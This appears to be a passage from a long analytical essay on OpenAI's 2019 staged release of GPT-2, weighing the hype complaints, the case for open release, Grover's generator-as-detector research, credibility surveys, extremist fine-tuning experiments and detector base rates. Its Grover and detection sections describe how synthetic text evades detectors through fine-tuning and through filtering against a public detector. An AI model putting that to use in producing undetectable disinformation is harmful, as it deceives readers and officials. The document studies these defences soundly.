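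An ordinary method can still produce a new ability, and misuse depends on the ability. Lipton's phrase "science-as-usual" is therefore a good reply to claims that GPT-2 was a scientific breakthrough, but a weak one to worries about fake comments. Lipton himself had regarded machine-written deception as a real risk since 2015, when he trained a simpler kind of network to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He was puzzled by OpenAI's apparent belief that its model was special enough for withholding it to achieve anything.

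Some of GPT-2's measured abilities were less impressive than they first looked. Radford and colleagues had tested whether it could work out what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "they" means the lions or the zebras in "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators." It was right about 70% of the time, a record. Mitchell (2019) reports in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* that the score fell to 51%, about what guessing would give, when a group at the Allen Institute wrote new questions without accidental clues (for instance, that "lions" and "predators" often occur near each other). This undermines the idea that GPT-2 understood what it wrote. It has less bearing on deception, because a fake review can fool its readers even if the program that wrote it understood nothing.

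Lipton also asked why any of this was news. A reader who directed a health-communication centre at Northwestern University replied in the comments that specialists had lost perspective. He had known about machine learning since the 1980s but had no idea that programs could now write passages this long and coherent. Lipton agreed that the public should hear about the state of the art, but thought that a splashy press release attached to a poorly explained policy was the wrong way to tell them.

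### "They picked the best samples"

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, called OpenAI's samples "admittedly cherry-picked". OpenAI had disclosed both the selection and the number of attempts, which partly answers the charge of hype, because a laboratory trying to hide the failure rate would not have done so.

Press coverage did not always repeat this disclosure, however. The Next Web reprinted the story about stolen nuclear material without mentioning that OpenAI had chosen which samples to show. In The Verge's launch report, David Luan, OpenAI's vice-president of engineering, said the recycling essay could have earned a good score on the SAT, the American university entrance test. He and his colleagues also stressed that the essay was a bit of a fluke, but the SAT comparison is much easier to remember.

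Outsiders who tried the models also selected their examples. Mitchell typed a false sentence linking vaccines to autism into an online demonstration of the 774M model and received a confident passage that cited two real but irrelevant scientific papers. It unnerved her, and she wrote that she began to understand why OpenAI had hesitated. She also reported that she ran the program several times before it produced something coherent, and that the passage contradicted itself by saying that vaccines "may not cause autism". Her test shows that a patient person could get fluent falsehoods out of a model half the size of the full one, but not how often this would happen or whether the passage would have persuaded anyone.

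### "Reporters saw it before researchers did"

Matt Gardner, a language researcher, wrote on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". The EFF thought giving journalists access before researchers made it hard for anyone to say how advanced or alarming the model was. Rao also blamed the embargo, and reporters who, in his view, had accepted the story OpenAI prepared for them.

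Brundage answered that OpenAI had warned journalists about the model's failures and hoped they would find more by using it. They did, he said, "but perhaps not to the same extent we imagined". He added that OpenAI was considering inviting more people to test the model. The Verge's trial partly supports him. Vincent gave the model an antisemitic opening and printed the result, which attributed a book called *The Jews in Power* to the Nazi propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. He also quoted a skeptical outsider, Ani Kembhavi of the Allen Institute, who said that scoring 56% on some task "doesn't look so good" in the real world.

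A reporter with a few hours and a text box can find striking outputs but cannot easily measure how often they occur or compare them with those of earlier models, as researchers could have done. Fear of a leak does not explain why the press got access before researchers. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, says the press received limited access to a demonstration version, and OpenAI could have offered university researchers the same access without sharing any weights. Of all the complaints about the launch, OpenAI answered this one least well.

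### The commercial motive

According to Lipton, Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the danger claim as clickbait. Ryan Lowe, a researcher at McGill University, explained the theory behind that accusation in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). On this theory, news outlets cover research more eagerly when they can present AI as dangerous, so withholding the model would make OpenAI better known and its safety work seem more valuable. Lowe noted that OpenAI clearly wanted coverage, since it would not otherwise have given journalists access. Lipton saw a pattern, because OpenAI had earlier got coverage in the New York Times for the unsurprising finding that a program trained towards the wrong goal learns unwanted behaviour.

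OpenAI needed money, so it had more to gain from attention. It was a non-profit in February 2019. In March it created a company that could take investment, with each investor's return capped at 100 times the sum invested. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI named Microsoft its "preferred partner" for commercialising its research. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of a 2020 profile by the journalist Karen Hao, describes these events alongside the critics' charge that OpenAI had overdramatised GPT-2.

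Hao later wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI. In a reader's notes on the book, Wink (2025) writes that the company needed more computing power than it could pay for, and that a demonstration of GPT-2 was enough for Bill Gates to approve Microsoft's investment. A reader's notes are weak evidence of what happened in a meeting, but if these are right, GPT-2 helped bring in the billion dollars.

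None of this establishes why OpenAI withheld the model. A new corporate structure takes more than a month to plan, so some of OpenAI's leaders presumably knew in February that they would soon be looking for investors. That gave the company something to gain from attention, but a company can also profit from a warning that its staff believe. Gates, on this account, responded to seeing what the model could do, and OpenAI could have shown him that whether or not it had published the weights or mentioned danger.

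The order of events is some evidence against the theory that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in order to sell it. If that had been the motive, OpenAI would have had most reason to keep the model closed after Microsoft's investment, but it published the 774M version the following month and the full model in November. These releases do not count against the theory that OpenAI wanted publicity, because it had already received the press coverage by then.

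Hao is among OpenAI's harshest critics, but her reporting on the internal decision suggests that it was not a marketing plan. She told Big Think that she came to see the episode as the first clash between two factions. People she calls "doomers", who feared that advanced AI might kill everyone, led the effort to withhold GPT-2 and wanted time to make their models safer. The "boomers", who expected AI to bring great benefits, had not wanted to withhold it and resented being criticized for a policy they did not believe in. If OpenAI had staged the episode for attention, some of its own staff would probably not have been upset about the reaction.

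Her account raises a different difficulty, because the announcement was about spam, impersonation and fake news and did not mention AI killing everyone. If that fear drove the decision, OpenAI gave the public a real reason but not the main one. OpenAI came close to saying so in a 2025 post that Nolan quotes. The company explained that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump and thought it could prepare only by practising.

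Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, rejected this. He wrote that none of the caution over GPT-2 rested on such an expectation and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it. In 2025, Brundage had his own past work to defend, and OpenAI had its current practice of releasing systems and learning from their use. In interviews from nearer the time, staff talked about elections and "deep fakes for text", which fits Brundage's version better, but they also described the decision as partly symbolic. Different people at OpenAI probably had different reasons for it.

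### False, unproven or insincere

Calling the danger claim "hype" can mean that the claim was false, that it was unproven, or that OpenAI did not believe it. Critics often switched between these accusations without noticing, although each needs different evidence.

Rao and the EFF argued that the danger was unproven, and the February documents alone are enough to show that they were right. Brundage spoke of consulting experts, but that did not supply the missing analysis.

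In February 2019, critics who said GPT-2 was not dangerous had no better evidence than OpenAI had for saying it was. The Next Web reasonably wrote that there was "nothing definitively dangerous" about GPT-2, but a few paragraphs later it wrote that it was "clearly not the case" that the system was too dangerous, which did not follow. After OpenAI released a larger version, the same site's *This AI-powered text generator is the scariest thing I've ever seen* described its writer as "legitimately terrified". Neither article's tone is evidence about harm, but the reversal shows how little basis the site had for its first judgement.

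In 2024, Clark compared the decision to that of a trader who is right about where a market will go but wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). On that view, the warning was premature for GPT-2 but sound for its successors. Clark can make this defence because OpenAI had written about language models in general, but it does not explain why GPT-2 itself had to stay closed.

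Bad faith is the most serious accusation and has the weakest support. Proving it would take something like a message in which staff agreed that the model was harmless and planned to say otherwise. Reporters have found nothing of the kind. They have found that some employees were alarmed and others irritated, which suggests that the people who pressed for withholding the model were sincere. Despite his mockery, Lipton thought it plausible that OpenAI's researchers had been "genuinely concerned" when they saw the fake articles. He also thought they had a habit of seeking outsize attention, which is consistent with real concern.

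The remaining complaint was about how OpenAI publicized its decision, and people could share it while supporting the staged release. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute, which released its own text generator, Grover, in stages. In August 2019 he told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted" (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

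## The case for open release as the better protection

Some critics shared OpenAI's worry about misuse but still wanted it to publish the model. They saw the danger as a reason for openness, because the people exposed to synthetic text (text written by a language model) needed to know about it and study it. Hugh Zhang trusted the public to learn scepticism, while a team at the University of Washington put more trust in detectors.

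### Zhang's argument

Zhang was an editor at The Gradient and a researcher in Stanford's language-processing group. His 2019 essay there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, is the one that Zelikman was answering. It calls OpenAI "correct to be concerned about potential misuse" and then argues against withholding in five steps:

1. Technologies that people can misuse are broadly either destructive or deceptive. Destructive ones, such as the atom bomb or an engineered virus, act on the physical world. Deceptive ones, such as doctored video, act on people's minds.
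2. Society has to restrict the most dangerous destructive technologies, because knowing about fallout does not save anyone from it.
3. Deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do. Someone who has heard of speech synthesis will doubt a recording of Barack Obama speaking Chinese.
4. A text generator is a deceptive technology.
5. The best protection is therefore to make its abilities as widely known as possible, which means publishing it.

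Zhang added that refusing to publish would not be enough even for a destructive technology, because others would rediscover it within years or months unless stopped by force.

Zhang's evidence was the history of photography. Stalin had his executed enemies removed from photographs, and propagandists altered protesters' signs in photographs to show support for the Bolsheviks. Few people then knew that a photograph could be altered. Photoshop later made the same tricks easy enough for high-school students, and Zhang thought society had come through "relatively unscathed" because everyone knows about Photoshop. The Stalin example supports his argument less than he wanted, since a Soviet citizen who spotted the retouching could hardly have said so in public. Photoshop is better evidence, but it is only one case.

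The last step of this argument is the weakest. People can learn that a program can write fake news without having the model's weights, and many had already learned it from the alarmed headlines in February. Zhang replied that only specialists read a laboratory's blog, while things that other people build from published code reach a wider audience. A website showing faces of people who do not exist had reached the top of Product Hunt, a site that ranks new products, and an AI-generated portrait had sold at auction for nearly half a million dollars. GPT-2 fits this reply poorly, because it became famous before the full model was released.

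He had other reasons for wanting the weights published. Researchers work faster when they can build on a model without first reconstructing it, and he feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI, which he believed was the first to refuse to open its work for safety reasons. He also wanted outsiders to be able to check results. He wrote that nobody doubted OpenAI's results because its earlier open work had earned trust, but that less honest laboratories would benefit if checking became less common. Without the full model, he could not generate his own samples for his essay. He criticised GPT-2's unselected samples, then had to add a correction because he had linked to the wrong page, and conceded that the real ones were much closer to OpenAI's chosen texts.

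A doctoral student at Berkeley told Shevlane that he distrusted other people's advances until he could probe them himself, and he saw openness as the way a field finds out what a model can do. But he said the same probing reveals whether people can misuse the model, and "at that point, it's too late".

Zhang's one concession was to accept a small delay between the paper and the code for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology, so that a quick attacker could not get ahead of a public still absorbing the news. If OpenAI thought GPT-2 was such a case, he said, it should commit to publishing by a specific date in the near future. This is closer to staged release than the titles of the two Gradient essays suggest. The remaining difference is that, with a fixed date, OpenAI could not have extended the wait on its own judgement. It would also have had to publish, or break its word, if it discovered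 serious misuse in the meantime.

### One forgery and a thousand comments

Zhang's main examples are single forgeries, such as a photograph or a recording, which a viewer who knows about editing can doubt and check against another source. Faked grassroots support, the misuse that most worried Zelikman, works differently. It misleads readers about how many citizens are commenting, and no individual comment, such as "I support this rule," has to contain anything false.

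Suppose 1,000 real people write to a regulator about a proposed rule, 800 of them against it, and a lobbyist adds 1,000 machine-written comments in favour. An official who suspects nothing counts 1,200 for and 800 against. One who knows about text generators but cannot tell which comments are fake will probably disregard them all. Awareness then prevents the lobbyist from faking a majority, but the official still ignores the 800 real opponents.

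Zelikman compared the argument that awareness would protect people to telling those who cannot stop a flood to learn to live underwater. He quoted Howard's warning that machine-written prose could "drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter". He agreed with Zhang that people cannot counter a technology they have never heard of, but they disagreed about whether hearing of it would be enough.

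General distrust can also do harm. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) responded to the proposal that researchers should simply warn society about fake text. They argued that adjusting to less trustworthy information is a burden, especially if people also stop believing true information. OpenAI, like Zhang, hoped the public would become more sceptical. A little more doubt about anonymous comments would do readers hardly any harm, but if they also came to doubt accurate news reports, people embarrassed by those reports could dismiss them more easily.

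Shevlane and Dafoe also give a reason to doubt Zhang's division of technologies. They argue that whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more depends heavily on whether a defence exists and how easily it spreads. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and computers install the fix automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix, and the fixes are harder to spread. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

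Some deception, like the locks, exploits a weakness that is hard to remove. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by telephone, and recognising people by voice is too useful a habit to abandon. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in "a significant fraction of cases". They did not count the other benefits of open science, so a laboratory could accept their conclusion and still decide to publish.

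Shevlane and Dafoe thought publishing would help defenders less because nobody could patch society against fake text. The EFF also saw that no patch was possible, but concluded that OpenAI therefore had nothing to wait for. It held that the risk would only grow as powerful institutions rebuilt the model while the public understood it less. The EFF's position depends on people being able to find another way to detect synthetic text or manage its effects, and a group of researchers set out to provide one.

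### How Grover worked

OpenAI had offered Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and his team only a demonstration version of a middle-sized model. According to Shevlane, the team could not change how that version sampled its words. OpenAI's top-k sampling leaves a pattern that detectors find easily, and Zellers wanted to study text that was harder to detect. He and his colleagues, some of them at the Allen Institute, therefore built their own model, Grover, between April and late May 2019.

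Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, borrowed a practice from computer security called threat modelling, in which defenders work out what an attacker would do and prepare for it. They copied GPT-2's design at 124M, 355M and 1.5B parameters, but trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles from 5,000 sites. They treated each article as a set of five fields and modelled their joint probability:

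$$p(\text{domain},\ \text{date},\ \text{authors},\ \text{headline},\ \text{body})$$

During training, Grover's developers randomly split each article's fields into two groups and had the model predict one group after the other, so that it learned to write any field from the others. A user could supply a newspaper's web address, a date and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". Grover would write the article in that newspaper's style, then invent an author, then produce a better headline. GPT-2 did not offer this control, which matters to a propagandist who needs text to stay on message.

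The team paid people to rate 100 articles of each of four kinds, with three raters per article. Propaganda from real websites scored 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and Grover's rewritten versions scored 2.42. Grover's imitations of reputable news scored lower than the originals. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the scores mostly reflect style.

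### The generator as its own detector

To build a detector, Zellers and colleagues took a slightly earlier copy of Grover, added a layer that outputs "human" or "machine", and trained it on 5,000 articles of each kind. They did the same with other models and tested them all on new articles, half of them written by the largest Grover, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy on the largest Grover's articles |
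|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5B | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355M | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355M | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340M | 68.0% |
| Grover | 124M | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 67.7% |
| BERT | 110M | 67.2% |

The team's summary compares 92% accuracy for Grover with 73% for the best existing detectors (slightly higher than the 70.1% in the detailed results). Much of that gap comes from size, because the Grover model that scored 92% had more than four times as many parameters as any rival. Among detectors of about 355M parameters, Grover led by nine points, and among the smallest by fewer than four. Grover had also trained on news from the start, whereas GPT-2 had not. The results support the claim that a generator is good at recognising its own text, but less strongly than the summary's figures suggest.

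In the team's explanation, a language model trains only on human writing, but when it generates an article it has to continue from its own slightly odd words, so it drifts further from human language as the text gets longer. Nucleus sampling limits the drift by excluding the least likely words, but their absence can also reveal that the text is synthetic. If sampling keeps a share $p$ of the probability at each word, the chance that a human text of $n$ words uses only permitted words is about $p^n$. For $p=0.96$ and 500 words, that is roughly one in 700 million. A text with no unlikely words is therefore almost certainly synthetic, and the model that generated it provides the best measure of which words were unlikely.

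Zellers and colleagues concluded that if laboratories kept generators private, there would be "little recourse" against attackers. Their detector also needed examples of the attacker's output. With a handful of articles from the largest version of their generator, Grover, the detector's accuracy stayed near 50%. It rose to about 78% when they combined between 16 and 256 such articles with thousands from the 355-million-parameter version. A public generator lets defenders produce as many examples as they like.

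In November, OpenAI reported a finding that it called "in part contrary" to Grover's. Solaiman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that analyses text but does not generate it, and it detected GPT-2's writing more accurately than a GPT-2 model of the same size did. If that holds generally, defenders need samples of a generator's output more than the generator itself. OpenAI had been publishing such samples since May. The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because they used different generators and different kinds of text, and Zellers's team had tested BERT, not RoBERTa.

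A fixed stock of samples also goes out of date. OpenAI's partners at Middlebury found that fine-tuning a generator on extremist writing made its output much harder for Grover to recognise. Defenders who have the weights can fine-tune their own copies and train a detector on the results. Attackers can also use a public detector to discard any output it catches. Shevlane and Dafoe report that articles generated by Grover became harder to detect after this kind of filtering, until the detector had trained on many of the articles that got through.

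A detector also helps only if someone uses it. Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan news articles on upload, as YouTube scans videos, and have people check the results. Shevlane wondered whether websites would pay for this and whether users would accept it, and Zellers conceded to him that detectors were not the "be-all and end-all". The team ran its experiments on whole news articles and listed machine-written comments as a separate threat for others to study. A detector that scores well on articles is therefore of little help to the official with 2,000 comments to read.

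### How the team released it

Zellers and his colleagues published their code, the smaller generators and detectors of every size. They gave the weights of the largest generator to researchers who applied, and more than 30 teams received them, while OpenAI had four partners. The vetting was light, as Zellers told Shevlane that he googled each applicant's name and that an educational address helped. In September 2019, two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, the team published the largest generator as well, explaining that several similar models were already public.

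In *Why We Released Grover*, an essay for The Gradient, Zellers gave three reasons for releasing the model. Existing models were not good or controllable enough to do significant damage without a lot of human labour. A serious attacker could train a larger model, since Grover had cost only $35,000, including $10,000 to collect the data. Researchers also needed the weights to develop defences, because an interface limited enough to stop misuse would obstruct their work.

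The first reason is hard to reconcile with the team's own paper, which calls the threats "real and dangerous" and reports that people trusted Grover's propaganda more than the human originals. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, changed position more openly. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that he first criticised OpenAI's delay because such models were not dangerous, then published his own team's model on the grounds that their dangers called for openness. He favoured openness both times, which suggests that his commitment to it came before his reasons. Shevlane and Dafoe also object to basing the argument on the most capable attackers, since a release mostly helps weaker ones.

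Shevlane argued that releasing 1,000 machine guns together with 1,000 bulletproof vests would make the world more dangerous, and asked Zellers why releasing a generator together with a detector would make it safer. Zellers agreed that he would not give everyone a machine gun, but said that researchers should have them so that they could work on better protection. That reply justifies his team's decision in June to share the largest model only with researchers, but it does not justify giving the model to everyone, which is what Zhang wanted.

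### Who could study the model

Zellers had the money and computing power to build a substitute for GPT-2, but most academics did not. In the panel discussion reported by VentureBeat, Anandkumar said that withholding the model would hurt students and researchers in marginalised communities, who have the fewest resources, and would do little to stop malicious groups from copying it. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) quotes Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, calling the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without a lasting gain in safety.

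The complaint is persuasive because a price barrier keeps people out regardless of their intentions. Shevlane puts the computing cost of a copy at roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which is as prohibitive for a doctoral student as for a spammer but would not stop a government.

The EFF was more concerned that OpenAI's decision would weaken the expectation that everyone publishes. Companies already had commercial reasons to keep data and code to themselves, and that expectation was one of the few pressures on them to share. If a respected non-profit could set it aside on its own authority, richer companies might follow. The EFF asked OpenAI to at least offer academics the full model. Lawfare accepted that closed publication systematically favours large institutions but credited OpenAI with reducing the problem by sharing with trusted partners, though there were too few partners to reduce it by much.

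OpenAI had an answer to the claim that academics were the right people to judge the danger. One person Shevlane interviewed said that AI researchers could help a great deal with detection but had no idea how someone might use a model to topple a government in East Africa, which was a question for experts on disinformation. Shevlane suspected that researchers preferred the technical questions partly because those led to papers. He still thought that the narrow access had weakened the staged release, partly because it left OpenAI's small policy team with most of the work. It also shut out two master's students at Brown University who wanted to study GPT-2. They could not get the model from OpenAI, so they built a copy and published it.

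## How strong was the evidence of danger?

Few outsiders could run the larger models, so most of the evidence about them came from OpenAI and its partners. In February 2019 OpenAI had samples it had selected and some reasoning about how people might use the model. By November it also had two surveys from Cornell, a study of extremist propaganda from Middlebury, tests of a detector, and nine months of monitoring online forums. Solaiman and colleagues published most of this in their report, which includes papers from Cornell and Middlebury but none from the partners at Oregon or Texas.

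| Question | Evidence in February 2019 | Evidence by November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Do readers find the text believable? | Samples that OpenAI had chosen | Two Cornell surveys |
| Can people adapt the model to a harmful purpose? | A remark that it could write product reviews to order | Middlebury's fine-tuned versions, and an outside study of fake reviews |
| Is anyone misusing it? | None | Monitoring of public forums |
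| Can a program recognise its text? | None | A detector that was right about 95% of the time |
| Does the text change what people think or do? | None | None published |

### The first Cornell survey

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain, founder of the privacy group Politiwatch, ran the first survey in July 2019. *Not Your Father's Bots*, their *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted in Majalla, describes the kind of campaign they had in mind. A person writes the opening of a false story, including its main lie, and GPT-2 writes the rest.

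To imitate this, they took the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report on the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They had GPT-2 write 20 continuations and kept the three that seemed most convincing. Each of 500 people recruited online read the two real paragraphs, followed either by the rest of the real article or by one of the three continuations. Of those who read the real article, 83% found it credible, compared with 72% for the best continuation and 58% for the worst.

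In August, OpenAI summarised these results by saying people found GPT-2's texts "almost as convincing" as real Times articles. It quoted the 72% figure but not the 58%, though a footnote disclosed that a person had selected the texts. About 125 people read each version, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly seven to nine points.

Kreps, McCain and Brundage later published the whole series of experiments in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). Brundage worked at OpenAI, which gave the other two early access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement. Kreps paid for the research herself. The appendix prints the texts, and they are worse than the scores suggest. The paper gives two examples of errors that the team tried to screen out: a congressman who chairs a committee that does not exist, and a statement that "DPRK" is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Both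 errors are in the texts that respondents read. Most of those who read the text with the imaginary committee called it credible, although it also contains a quotation about "comprehensive sports management restoration along the iron road".

Some readers probably skimmed. They had also just read two paragraphs of real New York Times reporting, which must have made the text that followed seem somewhat more credible. This setup was a fair test of the campaign Kreps and McCain imagined, but it means the 72% figure does not measure the effect of GPT-2's prose alone.

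The survey also lacked a version with a false ending written by a person, so it could not measure the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. If a hired writer's ending would also have scored about 72%, GPT-2 would save a propagandist money on wages but would not fool more readers.

About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media. The share was statistically indistinguishable among those who read the least credible synthetic text. Kreps and McCain treated this as a sign of danger, and it suggests that poor text can spread. But it suggests just as much that better text might not spread much further, in which case a larger model would add little to the danger.

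The size of the model Kreps and McCain tested matters most for judging OpenAI's decision. They used the version anyone could download, which in July was the 355M model, less than a quarter the size of the full one. The best-known evidence that GPT-2 could fool people therefore concerned a model OpenAI had already released. In the post that released the 774M model, OpenAI wrote that this result, together with the research on Grover, made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

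By September, the team had repeated the exercise with hand-picked texts from the two larger models. Kreps and colleagues report that readers found these texts about as credible as the real article, and in one case more credible.

### The automated follow-up

The hand-picked texts could show what a patient person might get from GPT-2, but not what the model usually produced. On 16 and 17 October, about three weeks before the final release, Kreps and McCain ran a survey using texts that no one had hand-picked.

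OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the 355M, 774M and 1.5B models, all from the first sentence of the same article about the ship. A short program removed advertisements, invitations to subscribe and unfinished last sentences, but discarded no story. For each model, about 200 people each read a different story and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

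| Model | Mean credibility score | Gain over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | Not applicable |
| 774M | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The increase in credibility score from the 355M model to the 774M model was statistically significant, but the increase from 774M to 1.5B was not. If the rescaling turned totals of 3 to 12 into scores of 1 to 10, the 1.5B model's score of 6.91 corresponds to an average rating just below 3, or "somewhat" believable, accurate and clear. Nobody in this survey read the real article, so the results don't show how far below genuine journalism that is.

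The difference between the 774M and 1.5B models was not statistically significant but may still be real, and Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more respondents. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* has enough information to estimate roughly how large it could be. The variance of the sum of three ratings is nine times their average covariance, divided by the reliability coefficient. For the 1.5B model, the published figures give $9\times0.351/0.837\approx3.8$, so the standard deviation is about 1.9 points. With 200 readers per model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to +0.6 points. The survey is therefore compatible with no improvement from 774M to 1.5B, and also with one nearly as large as the improvement from 355M to 774M.

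An average is also a poor measure of what a propagandist would gain, because a propagandist can discard the bad stories. Of about 200 readers, 38 gave the full model's story a score of 9 or 10, compared with 28 for the 774M model. Someone who needed stories of that quality would have had to read about five drafts from the full model for each usable one, compared with seven from the 774M model. This gap could also easily be due to chance, but it bears on OpenAI's original worry about the cost of deception.

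Respondents' comments show what some of them were judging. One noticed that a story from the 355M model described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Another gave an opinion about Trump, writing, "Sounds like something Trump would let happen". Several suspected fake news, and none suggested that a program had written the story. The questionnaire did not ask about authorship, so the lack of such comments is weak evidence that respondents could not tell.

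Every story in both surveys started from the same article. The results are therefore some evidence about foreign news that few readers can check, but much weaker evidence about product reviews, phishing emails or comments on a proposed rule.

### Propaganda and fake reviews

Middlebury's researchers asked whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their purposes. They collected writings and speeches from four ideologies (white supremacism, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism) and fine-tuned a version of the model on each collection. They generated about 50 texts from each version, then counted the characteristic words and used software to sort the texts by topic. The texts grouped clearly by ideology, and fine-tuning quickly gave them the vocabulary of their sources.

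Fine-tuning GPT-2 could produce extremist text, as anyone who knew the technique would have expected. Some passages kept to their ideology for a paragraph, while others drifted into nonsense, and the white supremacist version of the model produced a long attack on Christianity before returning to its usual themes. The researchers argued that this unevenness might not matter much, because extremists often want to flood a conversation under a video or in a forum, where a comment's stance counts for more than its reasoning.

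The researchers had not yet tested whether people would mistake the generated texts for real ones, though they planned to survey experts and ordinary readers. They also compared ideologies rather than model sizes, so OpenAI could not use their study to judge how much more useful the full model would be to an extremist than a version already online.

In November, OpenAI described the finding as showing that "extremist groups can use GPT‑2 for misuse". But researchers with technical skills had produced the result, and any extremist users were still hypothetical.

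An outside study by Adelani and others, cited by Solaiman and colleagues, came closer to a practical fraud. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write fake Amazon and Yelp reviews that were coherent and convincing to people. OpenAI had raised this possibility in February. But they used the 124M model, which OpenAI had thought safe enough to publish on the first day. The smallest model was apparently good enough for short texts such as reviews, which weakens that reason for withholding the largest one.

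### What the monitoring could see

OpenAI's monitoring of online forums told it most about two of its three groups of possible misusers, the amateurs and the moderately skilled programmers.

After the February announcement, OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and it attributed their interest to press coverage of the announcement. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved understood little about machine learning. OpenAI found a few explicit public plans for misuse but no sign that anyone had the means to carry them out. By November it had seen talk of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so. It concluded that the threat from less skilled groups was "not as immediate as we previously thought".

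This finding was informative about those groups because amateurs who want to cause trouble online tend to look for help and boast about their plans. If many of them had been trying, some trace should have turned up. They were also some of the people withholding the model could hinder, so in that respect it made sense for OpenAI to look at them.

Besides missing well-resourced groups, OpenAI's monitoring could miss anyone who kept their misuse quiet, because OpenAI searched for discussion of misuse rather than for the generated text itself. Someone who generated 500 comments at home and posted them under false names, without telling anyone, would have left no forum discussion for OpenAI to find. In November, OpenAI accurately reported "no strong evidence of misuse", but its search could not have found the most competent cases.

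Solaiman and colleagues expected the situation to change once someone built an easy public tool for generating text in bulk. They compared such a tool to LOIC, a simple program that let unskilled people join attacks that knock websites offline. They could not predict when such a tool would appear.

### How accurate a detector has to be

If websites could reliably detect synthetic text, they could remove it, and publishing GPT-2 would be much less dangerous. OpenAI's best detector, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, was about 95% accurate on the full model's output. OpenAI tested it on 5,000 passages of human writing from GPT-2's training collection and 5,000 passages generated by GPT-2.

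Those passages were about 350 words long. Accuracy was lower on shorter passages and only passed 90% at around 70 words, so it would be below the headline figure for many online comments. Accuracy also depended on how the text was generated. A detector trained on the output of one sampling method could do badly on text from another, and text from larger models was harder to detect.

In August OpenAI had written that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. That may sound excessive, but on most websites people write nearly all the posts, so even a low error rate produces many false accusations. Suppose that a detector makes both kinds of mistake equally often, so that it classifies a fraction $a$ of human posts correctly and the same fraction of synthetic ones. If a fraction $\pi$ of all posts is synthetic, the share of its flags that are right is

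$$\frac{a\pi}{a\pi+(1-a)(1-\pi)}$$

Take a million posts, of which 1% are synthetic. There are 10,000 synthetic posts to catch and 990,000 human ones to leave alone.

| Accuracy | Synthetic posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

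If one post in a hundred were synthetic, a website that deleted everything a 95% accurate detector flagged would remove about five human-written posts for every synthetic one. This problem didn't show up in OpenAI's test because half the passages were synthetic, and at that ratio 95% of the flags are correct. If only one post in a thousand were synthetic, half the flags would be wrong even at 99.9% accuracy.

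A website can set its detector to flag only the most obvious cases, so that it wrongly accuses fewer people but misses more synthetic posts. When Middlebury's researchers tested Grover's detector on their propaganda, it missed most of the synthetic texts but almost never flagged human ones. Suppose a detector catches only 20% of synthetic posts and wrongly flags one human post in a thousand. In the same million posts, it would flag 2,000 correctly and 990 wrongly, so about two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

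The researchers noted that such a detector could still expose an organised campaign. At that error rate, an honest group of accounts that posted 1,000 texts would collect about one flag. A group with 20 flags from the same number of posts would deserve a closer look, even if nobody could prove that any particular post was synthetic. The evidence came from an early experiment with a small sample, but it offered a more practical use for weak detectors than deleting posts one by one.

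People were no better than the programs at spotting generated text. Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Gehrmann and others, who built a tool that highlights improbable words. It raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54%, barely above guessing, to 72%. In another study, by Ippolito and others, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did no better than chance, while students who had first gone through several examples together did much better. Kreps and McCain also recruited their respondents on Mechanical Turk, so their results describe readers with no preparation. The students' results lend some support to Hugh Zhang's belief that the public could learn to be harder to fool, although most people will never get a group lesson.

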